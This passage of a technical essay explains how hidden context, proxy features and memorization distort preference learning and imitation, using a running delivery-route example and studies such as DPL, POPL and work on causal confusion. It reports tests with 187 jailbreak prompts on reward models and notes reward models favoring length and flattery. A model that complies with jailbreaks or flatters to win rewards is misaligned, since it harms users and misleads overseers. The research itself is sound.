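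Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one condition is sufficient for the learned ranking to agree with average utility. The condition is that the differences between each alternative's utility in a given context and its average utility are independent across alternatives and have the same distribution for each, with some further mild requirements. Ordinary random lapses might satisfy this. The washout doesn't, because it changes the short road's travel time but not the detour's, and the grant information fails for a similar reason. Hidden reasons that matter will often affect some options more than others, since a fact that affected every option equally would give nobody a reason to switch.

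No algorithm that uses only the comparisons can solve the problem in general. If a washout made the short road take 35 minutes instead of 60, its average would be 17.5 minutes and it would be the best choice. The driver would still prefer each of the other three roads to it on exactly 30% of trips. The two situations produce identical comparisons but have different best routes, so any such algorithm must get one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a similar pair of cases. Halpern and colleagues note that the difficulty remains when judges are inconsistent, unless their choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility.

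Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst-case loss when judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula with different utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose judges choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each makes only one comparison. Then for every training method, there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility.

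They found that an alternative called Nash learning has the best possible worst case, while RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when judges are very consistent. Without using scores, Nash learning looks for a model whose outputs win at least half of their comparisons against any other model's. But its results aren't always better. With the four routes above, Nash learning would always take the short road, because that road beats each of the others 70% of the time, while RLHF would choose the faster detour.

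### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* (DPL) to detect hidden context. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each alternative a probability distribution over scores. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, so the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents variation between hidden contexts, so it does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate.

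Their summary measure is the share of variance that the visible inputs explain:

r² = Var(mean scores) / [Var(mean scores) + average variance within each alternative]

With only the short road and the detour, the average travel times are 25 and 20 minutes, and the variance of these averages is 6.25. Travel times have a variance of 525 on the short road and 0 on the detour, for an average of 262.5. So r² is 6.25 / (6.25 + 262.5), or about 0.02, which means that almost all the variation in travel time comes from the state of the road.

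To test DPL, the researchers used a dataset from Anthropic in which judges had compared half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Combining the halves should have made the judges' instructions hidden context, but harmful requests were concentrated in the harmlessness half, so a model could infer the instructions from the request. The researchers therefore hid the instructions themselves by having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions.

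The normal version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined set. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets. Since 0.53 came from mixed instructions in the normal version and a single instruction in the categorical one, r² is useful for comparing datasets under the same method but has no obvious threshold for concern.

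They also tried to use the spread. The researchers collected 187 *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer), each with one safe and one harmful response. For risk-averse scoring, they judged each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with judges on helpfulness |
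|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, combined data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, DPL did worse on jailbreaks than an ordinary reward model. The improvement came from penalizing responses with a wide spread of predicted scores, such as very helpful answers to harmful requests.

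Risk aversion can lead to the wrong choice, though. With all four routes, DPL could attribute the spread to the short road, since the driver always ranks the other three in the same order. Risk-averse scoring would then put the short road last. That leads to the right choice if a washout causes a 60-minute delay, but the wrong one if the delay is 35 minutes.

### What a wide spread can mean

DPL can show that something is missing but can't identify what it is. As in the driver's log, a 70/30 split could come from washouts, from drivers who hate narrow lanes, or from careless judges. The company might respond to washouts with a road sensor, to differences between drivers with separate settings for each, and to careless judging with better quality control. It can't choose among these fixes from comparisons alone, although records of what happened on the trips might help.

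Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that when judges split nearly 50/50 between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be better in a way the judges fail to notice, and that more comparisons of the same kind generally can't show which is true. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, Xing found more cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than sampling noise would explain. Limited attention would produce such cycles, but they can also arise when attentive people want different things.

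DPL did poorly on real disagreements between judges. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. The original version, which uses a normal distribution, agreed with the judges' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% and 68% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same judgements. At picking out the pairs that strongly divided people, it scored 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues also used ties and the strength of each preference, the method's accuracy rose to the ordinary model's level, but its scores for detecting disagreement rose only to 0.62 and 0.58.

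They also read samples of the disagreements to find the causes. Over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Hidden context in ordinary chatbot data therefore seems to be mostly differences in standards. A driver who knows about a washout is a different case, and success at modeling one kind of hidden context does not guarantee success with the other.

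In the normal version, comparisons also can't determine the scale, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. (The unknown scale doesn't affect r², because all the variances grow by the same factor.) In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) determine the scale by adding two coarse labels to each response, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. They prove that this is enough to determine both the mean and the spread, and their method beat the alternatives on four datasets where judges disagreed.

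Absolute labels can supply the information that comparisons lack. If the company asked the driver whether the short road would take over 40 minutes today, the driver would say yes on 30% of trips if the road takes 60 minutes when washed out, and never if it takes 35. But Fang and colleagues made their labels with existing reward models and language models acting as judges. These receive only the text, so their labels can't add a fact that the text leaves out.

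### Keeping several reward functions

DPL also doesn't record which scores came from the same person. Suppose a route has two legs, and each leg is worth 10 to one driver and 0 to another. The totals are 20 and 0 if the same driver dislikes both legs, but both are 10 if each driver dislikes a different leg. DPL learns the same pair of distributions in both cases.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* and propose learning a set of complete reward functions instead. Their method, *Pareto optimal preference learning* (POPL), treats each comparison as a test that a candidate reward function passes or fails. It applies the tests in a random order and discards candidates that fail, but skips any test that every remaining candidate fails. The survivor goes into the next generation, and the process repeats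 with new shuffles and small random changes to the candidates. A shuffle that starts with a clear-road trip favors a candidate that scores the short road higher, while one that starts with a washout favors a candidate that scores the detour higher, so both kinds can survive.

In a simple grid world where one group of judges preferred the top door and another the bottom door, POPL found a good policy for each group without knowing which judges belonged to which. On the jailbreak test, it preferred the harmful response 17.6% of the time, or 15.0% with cautious scoring. Risk-averse categorical DPL did slightly better at 13.4%, a difference of only three of the 187 prompts. POPL's theoretical guarantee assumes that judges make no errors, but a mistaken comparison is as likely as a correct one to come first when the comparisons are shuffled.

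Someone still has to choose which reward function to use. For a driver with settled tastes, a few of their past comparisons might be enough to choose one. In the washout case, POPL could supply one function for clear days and another for flooded days, but choosing between them requires knowing the state of the road.

### Asking the same judge again

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, showed how to avoid the impossibility result when judges are inconsistent. If one person compares the same two options for the same task several times, the split between the answers shows how strongly that person prefers one option, and averaging these strengths across people can recover the ranking by average utility. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between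 any two options. Averaging the standard estimates requires a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because estimates from few repeats are biased.

Few datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early Chatbot Arena release with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that each repeat is a fresh and somewhat random choice, but people may remember their last answer. And it can't help with a judge who always gives the same answer. If the company asked the driver about the same trip ten times, the driver would answer the same way each time, whether a washout adds 60 minutes or 35.

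## When a visible feature takes the place of the hidden reason

So far, the planner's inputs have been the same on every trip to the village, so it could only average over the state of the road. Real inputs vary from trip to trip, and some features will correlate with the hidden reason, either because something connects the two or by chance. A model trained on the corrections will use any feature that helps predict them. A feature is a *proxy* if the model responds to it in place of the hidden reason.

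### Two depots

Suppose half the trips start from depot A and half from depot B. Each depot has its own short road to the village, with the same travel times as before. While the company collects its log, B's road is washed out on 60% of B's trips, and A's road is always clear. The short road is therefore still washed out on 30% of all trips, and the driver still always picks the right road. The planner now also receives the starting depot.

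The driver usually takes the short road from depot A and the detour from depot B. A planner that copies the most frequent choice for each depot will therefore always take the short road from A and the detour from B. Trips from A take 10 minutes and trips from B take 20, for an average of 15. The best possible average was 20 when the planner didn't have the depot as an input. Its agreement with the driver also rises, from 70% to 80%.

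Then the council repairs B's road, and A's road starts flooding on 60% of A's trips. The planner still sends A's vans down the short road and B's vans on the 20-minute detour. A's vans now average 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 minutes, and B's vans no longer need the detour.

| Rule | Average while B's road floods | Average after the flooding moves to A's road |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, who knows the state of the road | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
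| Detour from B only | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Always detour | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Always take the short road | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The planner now agrees with the driver on only 20% of trips, although the driver still follows the same rule. Smaller changes would have done less harm. The short road is worth taking when the chance of a washout is below 20%, so detouring only from B remains the best depot-based rule as long as that chance is below 20% for A and above 20% for B.

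### The omitted-variable formula

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. In the simplest case, the correction Y is a weighted sum of one visible feature X and the hidden reason U:

Y = aX + bU

Here a and b are fixed numbers. If we fit a straight line that predicts Y from X alone, its slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting for Y gives

a + b · Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

The first term, a, is the visible feature's actual influence on the correction. The coefficient b is how strongly the hidden reason influences the person. The fraction is how much U tends to rise in the training data when X rises by one unit.

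For the depots, let X be 1 for trips from B, U be 1 for a washout, and Y be 1 for a detour. The driver responds only to the washout, so a = 0 and b = 1. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the variance of X is 0.25, so the fitted slope is 0.6 even though the driver ignores the depot. When the flooding moves to A's road, the correct slope for prediction becomes −0.6, although a and b have not changed.

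More trips from the same months would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. The bias disappears if the hidden reason has no influence (b = 0) or has zero covariance with the visible feature. Models that can fit more than straight lines pick up proxies in the same way. A model trained by imitation averages the expert's choices over the hidden states, weighted by P(u | x), the chance of each hidden state given the visible inputs. That chance can change while the expert's behavior stays the same.

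### Stable links and coincidences

Rain would be a better proxy than the depot because rain causes washouts. It would still be a reason to worry if the flooding moved to the other road. The table compares several features that might accompany detours in the log.

| Visible feature | Why it accompanies detours | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain washes out the road | Better drainage |
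| Heavy traffic on the detour | Other drivers are avoiding the washout too | A washout at night, when few people are driving |
| Starting depot | B's road happened to be the one that flooded | Repairs, or a flood elsewhere |
| Revised arrival time | The system recalculates it once the driver turns onto the detour | Putting the planner in charge, since it must choose before any revision |

The log doesn't show which links will last. Testing the planner on held-out trips won't reveal the problem either, because those trips come from the same months and contain the same coincidence. The company needs someone who knows how roads flood, or it has to compare periods and places where conditions differed.

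Removing every proxy would also be a mistake. Using the depot as a proxy saves five minutes a trip while the pattern lasts, and the planner may have no better information.

### The brake light

The revised arrival time resembles the dashboard light in a hypothetical example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A model learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly on the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the model has braked. A model trained with the dashboard covered drives well because it has to respond to pedestrians instead.

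The pedestrian is in the picture, so no variable is hidden in this example. The model has relied on the wrong visible feature, an error researchers call *causal confusion*. Hidden reasons and causal confusion can both lead a model to use a proxy, but only in causal confusion could the model have learned the right rule from its inputs.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the extra input made the model better at predicting held-out recordings but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. Models that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than models without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

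To fix this, they trained one network that could act on any subset of the features, then found the right subset by experiment. They either let different versions act and compared the rewards, or asked the expert about situations where the versions disagreed. On two simple control tasks, they found the true causes within a few tens of trial runs. Asking the expert did not work on the video games. The delivery company could similarly test a depot rule against a rain rule, and the test would show that the depot rule was wrong if the flooding had moved by then. But it could not identify the true cause, because the state of the road is not among the planner's inputs.

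### Mistaking one's own actions for an expert's

An expert's earlier actions are an especially strong proxy for the hidden reason, because they reflect what the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed that a model goes wrong when it treats its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. When it acts alone, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

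The mistake is in how the model updates its beliefs. If u is the hidden state, a the action and o what happens next, then

P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) · P(a | u) · P(o | u, a)

The middle factor is the evidence that the choice of action gives about u. It should be included if someone who knew u chose the action. If the model chose the action without knowing u, the factor must be left out, and the probability that the prize is in each box stays at one half until the model looks inside one.

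The same mistake causes the latching described earlier. In a simulation with five levers, one of which paid out more often than the rest, the model that made this mistake settled on the wrong lever in two of three sample runs, while the corrected version settled on the best one every time.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake. People who write down a fact often have some reason to believe it. If a model guesses a fact and then continues from it, the guess can influence the rest of the text as if an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation makes the hidden information clear, and more when the conversation leaves it ambiguous.

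One solution is a training scheme similar to DAgger, which needs an expert to be available during training. Learning the same thing from recordings alone was still an open problem in 2021. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not be enough without assumptions about the hidden variable.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robots trained on much larger datasets still rely on proxies. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the training data.

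They then trained a real robot using π0, a model that turns images and written instructions into movements. In the training data, the first camera position always came with one instruction and the second position with another. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded on 20% of these new pairings. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75%. Using software to generate the missing views instead raised it to 55%.

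More varied data did not always help. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task exactly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes from this line of work that more data reduces the problem only when it adds the relevant variation.

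The robot could improve because the instruction was already among its inputs. Varied data can remove a false clue for the delivery planner, but it can't supply the state of the road, which is not among the planner's inputs. Suppose the company pools equal amounts of data from before and after the flooding moved. Each depot then has washouts on 30% of its trips, so the depot no longer predicts anything, and the planner is back to averages of 20 minutes at best.

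According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a model may use a proxy when it is easier to learn than the true cause, even if the true cause predicts the correct action better. It can also be hard to tell which feature the model is using. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each direction usually came with a particular background color. One diagnostic method wrongly attributed the robot's failures to the stacked book. Another traced them to demonstrations that paired a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data accordingly brought the success rate to 84%.

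Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained robot models to predict those features of future images that stay the same when the visual setting changes. Their model succeeded 69.1% of the time on a test that varies conditions such as the camera view, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative. General-purpose models can do much better on some of these tasks. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, used the same test and picked tasks that a specialized robot model did badly on. On one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time before receiving any corrections.

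In the main experiments by Guo and colleagues, an operator corrected a robot by taking over when it was about to fail, and a small add-on learned the difference between the operator's movement and the one the main model had proposed. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the main model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the add-on. When the add-on also received the main model's proposed movement as an input, the success rate fell to 40%.

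The researchers blame the drop to 40% on causal confusion, which they call "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem." The operator's reason is somewhere in the camera images, for example a plug that is about to miss its socket, but the proposed movement is a much simpler signal, so the add-on learns to base its corrections on that instead. A delivery planner would make the same mistake if it learned to overrule itself whenever it proposed the short road. Their proof, however, concerns a slightly different problem. It shows that with the extra input, learning the difference is equivalent to learning the operator's whole movement from scratch, which is difficult with few examples. Either explanation fits the drop.

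### Long answers and medical jargon

Reward models also use proxies. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from comparisons depended on the wrong features even when there were many comparisons. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues list length and flattery among the features that reward models for language models come to favor. In their experiments, they reduced several such biases by training the reward model to give the same score when an irrelevant feature changes, but somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant. At the depot, this method would stop the planner from using a misleading clue, but the planner would go back to averaging over washouts.

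A hidden fact about the judge can create a proxy too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who rate a chatbot's answers to their questions. These experts tend to ask about specialized topics and to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. If the data don't record who is an expert, a reward model can learn to favor jargon whenever a question is specialized, so that a patient who asks about a rare disease gets an answer written for a doctor.

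The topic plays the same role here as the depot. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the problem arises because people rate answers to their own questions. If the developers assigned questions to judges at random, the topic would no longer indicate the judge's expertise. The reward model would still average over the preferences of experts and patients, but it would not learn one group's preference as a property of the topic.

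### When copying is guaranteed to work

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, can be used to check in advance whether missing information will prevent a learner from matching an expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see.

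The positions affect the tail light. The positions and the tail light both affect what the driver does, and all three affect how well things turn out. To see whether copying will work, we delete the arrow from the action to the outcome and look for other paths between them. One of these is

action ← tail light → outcome

We then ask whether holding some of the visible variables fixed would block every remaining path. If it would, a learner that takes each action as often as the expert does, for each combination of those variables' values, will get the same results as the expert, whatever the probabilities in the graph are. Here it would not, because only the tail light could block this path and the learner can't see it, so the graph can't guarantee success. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that the graph guarantees successful imitation if and only if it passes this test. When it fails, the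 frequencies in a particular dataset sometimes still make imitation possible.

In a version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on whether the tail light matches the visible position. From what the learner can see, the tail light is equally likely to be on or off. The expert always succeeds, while a learner that copies the expert perfectly succeeds half the time. If the tail light affected only the driver's action and not the outcome, perhaps because drivers react to it out of habit, the path through the tail light to the outcome would disappear. Copying would then work, because averaging over a hidden reason is harmless when that reason doesn't affect the outcome.

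The washed-out road example fails the test because the road affects both the driver's choice and the travel time. Knowing the depot doesn't block that causal path, even in the months when the depot is useful. But the test only measures whether the planner can match the driver's 13 minutes, and a planner that fails it can still achieve 15 or 20 minutes.

A learner can sometimes match an expert even when some variables are hidden from it. In the car-horn example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, the learner can't hear the horns that the expert reacts to. If its cameras cover all the surrounding cars, it can work out the right response from what causes the horns and match the expert exactly. Without a side camera, it succeeds only half the time in the paper's numerical example.

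For a sequence of actions, the test starts from the last action and works backward, because a later action can sometimes cancel the effect of an earlier one that the learner couldn't copy. But in one example, the expert's second action is right only in combination with a first action based on hidden information. The learner can copy the second action perfectly and still fail, because it had to guess the first.

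Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, add that a hidden variable may matter only some of the time. A learner that can't see speed limits will average the expert's speeds and may take a winding road too fast. But in heavy traffic the expert's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so copying works. Accounting for such exceptions makes it NP-hard to decide in general whether copying can work, so no known method can decide this quickly for every large graph.

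In the delivery log, the driver always took the short road on A's trips because A's road had never flooded. Someone reading the log could easily conclude that A was an exception and that the state of the road had no influence on the driver's choice on those trips.

### When the hidden variable changes

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that will see the hidden variable once deployed but has only recordings that omit it to learn from. The delivery company would be in this position if it installed a road sensor after collecting its log.

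In the version with one depot, suppose the learning algorithm doesn't know the travel times or how often the road was washed out. The log shows that the driver took the short road on 70% of trips. This fits a driver who avoids washouts on a road that floods 30% of the time, but it fits equally well a driver who seeks them out on a road that floods 70% of the time. If the road now floods on 30% of trips, a planner that learned to seek out washouts would average 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 minutes, the worst result possible. Knowing that the old flood rate was 30% would rule out this mistake, but if the old rate had been 50%, both rules would fit even with the rate known.

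Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of experts exist whenever the hidden variable has no effect on how the situation develops and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. The recordings would look the same whether the expert was ideal or disastrous, which depends on an unknown reward. If the reward depends only on what the recordings contain, however, any policy that reproduces the recorded pattern of situations and actions does as well as the expert. For example, if the log included arrival times, it would contain no 60-minute trips, so a planner that matched it could not be driving into washouts. Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that a learner that receives rewards can use the recordings and still reach the best policy, even after an unknown shift.

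The recordings may also contain noise that the expert never saw. The method of Shao and colleagues, introduced earlier with the example of airline prices, separates the two influences by writing the recorded action as

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where sₜ is the visible situation, uₜ is what only the expert knew, and eₜ is noise that nobody saw. To keep the noise out, the method looks for a policy whose errors average out to zero given only the history from at least k steps ago, where k is the number of steps the noise takes to fade.

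In a simulation of ticket pricing, ordinary copying did little better than acting at random, whether or not it used the history. The new method came closest to the expert, especially when the noise faded after one step. When the noise took 20 steps to fade, the method lost most of its advantage over one that ignored the expert's private knowledge, because history that old contained little information about current demand.

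All of these results depend on assumptions about things the data don't show.

| Approach | What has to be true | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph tests, for one action or several | The graph has all the relevant variables and arrows, including hidden ones | Only partly; data can contradict a graph but can't rule out another hidden cause |
| Exceptions of the kind Jamshidi and colleagues describe | The hidden variable has no influence in certain visible situations | Sometimes from data, otherwise by asking the expert |
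| Matching recordings, as in Tennenholtz and colleagues | The reward depends only on recorded variables, and the recordings cover every hidden condition that will occur in use | Not from the recordings alone, because they omit the hidden variable |
| Separating knowledge from noise, as in Shao and colleagues | The noise is added to the action and fades within a known number of steps | Indirectly, with statistical tests; the number of steps generally can't be verified |

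The delivery company could check part of a graph by comparing how often detours occur at each depot. If the graph has the two roads flooding equally often, a log with detours on 60% of B's trips and none of A's contradicts it. But the log can't show whether the difference comes from a broken drain that will be repaired next month or from a riverbank that will flood every year, which an engineer could probably tell by looking at the road.

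## Whether corrections generalize or are memorized

A proxy helps as long as it stays linked to the hidden reason. If no visible feature predicts the corrections, a flexible model can still fit them by *memorizing*, or storing each corrected case separately. It then reproduces every correction in the log but does no better on new trips. A model *generalizes* from a correction if it changes its behavior in new cases where the same reason applies and keeps its behavior the same in other cases.

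### Three tests

To see which has happened, developers need to test the model on three sets of cases it did not train on. The first contains new cases where the reason for the correction applies, such as later trips to the village when the short road is washed out. The second contains similar-looking cases where the reason does not apply, such as trips to the same village when the road is clear. The third contains unrelated cases where the model's output should not change, such as trips to other villages.

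*RLVF* (2024) used tests like these on language models trained to follow written feedback. With the methods of the time, models that followed the feedback better where it applied also followed it more where it didn't. Researchers who edit single facts in a model run similar checks. *EngramEdit* (2026) made 2,000 edits, then tested 4,000 new wordings of the edited facts and 20,000 questions about unrelated facts.

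The sets need separate scores because an average can hide near-total failure on one of them. In one experiment in *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026), an agent had to learn that some facts about a scene had changed. After eight updates, it gave the new answer for only 12 of 192 changed facts but still gave the correct answer for 566 of 576 unchanged ones. Its combined score would have been 75%. After 32 updates, it gave the new answer for 190 of the 192 changed facts.

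Here is how several planners do on new trips to the village, counting a choice as right if it matches the driver's.

| Who chooses, and how | Right when the road is washed out | Right when the road is clear | Right on all new trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that ignores the corrections and always takes the short road | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| A planner that copies the most similar trip in the log | 30% | 70% | 58% |
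| A planner that always takes the detour | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| The driver | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For each of the three planners, the first two percentages add up to 100%. The planner's inputs don't show whether the road is washed out, so it takes the detour equally often in both cases. Raising the score on one test therefore lowers it on the other.

### Fitting what the inputs do not explain

When every trip had the same inputs, the planner couldn't even memorize the corrections. Real trips differ in the date, the departure time and the parcel numbers. Even if none of these is related to washouts, together they identify each trip, so the planner can memorize which road goes with it.

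The simplest way to do this is to look up the most similar trip in the log and copy the driver's choice. For a trip that is already in the log, the most similar trip is itself, so the planner agrees with the driver on 100% of the training trips. For a new trip, the match depends only on irrelevant details. The remembered choice is the short road 70% of the time, whatever the road is like today, so the chance that it agrees with the driver is

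0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A planner that had learned nothing from the corrections would agree 70% of the time. The 58% matches the score of the earlier planner that copied the driver's frequencies, because copying a trip that is similar only in irrelevant ways is the same as picking one of the driver's past choices at random. Taking a vote among the three most similar trips would raise agreement to 61%, and with more trips it would approach 70%.

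Memorizing lowers the training loss. A planner that gives the short road a probability of 70% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61 on the logged trips. One that gives 99% to whichever road it remembers has a loss of 0.01 on those trips but 1.94 on new ones. Testing on held-out trips from the same months would therefore reveal memorizing, even though it did not reveal that the depot was a misleading proxy.

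Language models have plenty of capacity to memorize corrections. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a fairly small model up to a million made-up facts about which country a place is in, and the model learned all of them. Some of the places had random identifiers for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

Learning individual cases takes time, however, and models learn the average first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and four other details. They tested each person's details in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so repeating a training sentence wasn't enough. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, much as a planner would learn the 70/30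 split. They then stopped improving for a period whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They learned each person's details only after this plateau.

Once the models had learned facts about individuals, they also gave confident but wrong answers about people absent from their training data. A planner that goes from predicting the 70/30 split to memorizing single trips would likewise become overconfident on new trips.

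### Answers that rest on facts the model lacks

The best evidence on what such training does to a language model comes from teaching it facts it doesn't know. Under the classification at the start, this is missing knowledge rather than a hidden reason, because the same question always has the same correct answer. Memorizing that answer helps if the question comes up again, whereas memorizing a correction prompted by a washout doesn't help even on an identical trip next week. But in both cases nothing the model already has explains the answer, so the model can fit it only by storing it.

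Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) started this line of experiments in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2, a Google language model. They asked it each factual question, such as where a town is or who founded a company, 170 times with varied prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

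The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models had learned everything in the set, and their answers to other questions had become worse. The table shows the accuracy on new questions of a model trained only on unknown facts.

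| How well the original model knew the answer | Training stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always gave it as its first choice | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Sometimes gave it as its first choice | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Gave it only in some random samples | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Never gave it | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model got every training fact right but answered only 3.2% of new questions of the same kind correctly. This is expected, since knowing where one town is doesn't tell anybody where another is. More surprisingly, the model also got questions wrong that it used to answer reliably, including questions of other kinds. For example, learning the locations of places made it worse at naming who founded a company.

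Training on facts that the original model sometimes got right gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on facts that it always got right. Most of the gain was on other facts that the model sometimes got right. Corrections may therefore generalize best when they draw on something the model has already partly learned.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the same effect in longer texts and in single claims within instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect on newer models. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the unknown facts out.

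### Learning to guess or losing old facts

One explanation is that the training teaches the model to guess. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that a human who demonstrates a task may know more than the model that copies the demonstration. The model learns to give the kind of answer the human gave, even when it lacks the knowledge behind it. Gao especially worried that the model "will silently roll the dice" instead of asking for what it needs. The delivery planner does this when it takes detours at random.

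In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested how training a model on facts it lacks affects its answers, using a smaller and a larger version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Each version answered a set of trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then trained the smaller model either on its own edited answers or on the larger model's, which contained facts the smaller one lacked. Training on the larger model's answers led to 125% more wrong answers on average.

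It also contained fewer instances of "I don't know", so the smaller model may simply have learned to answer more often. But the answers it gave were also less reliable. After five passes, 13% of them were wrong, compared with 6% for the model that trained on its own set.

The other explanation is interference, in which storing new facts damages old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on biographies of new people, the models lost much of the information they had stored about the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. A far simpler network that only stored associations behaved similarly.

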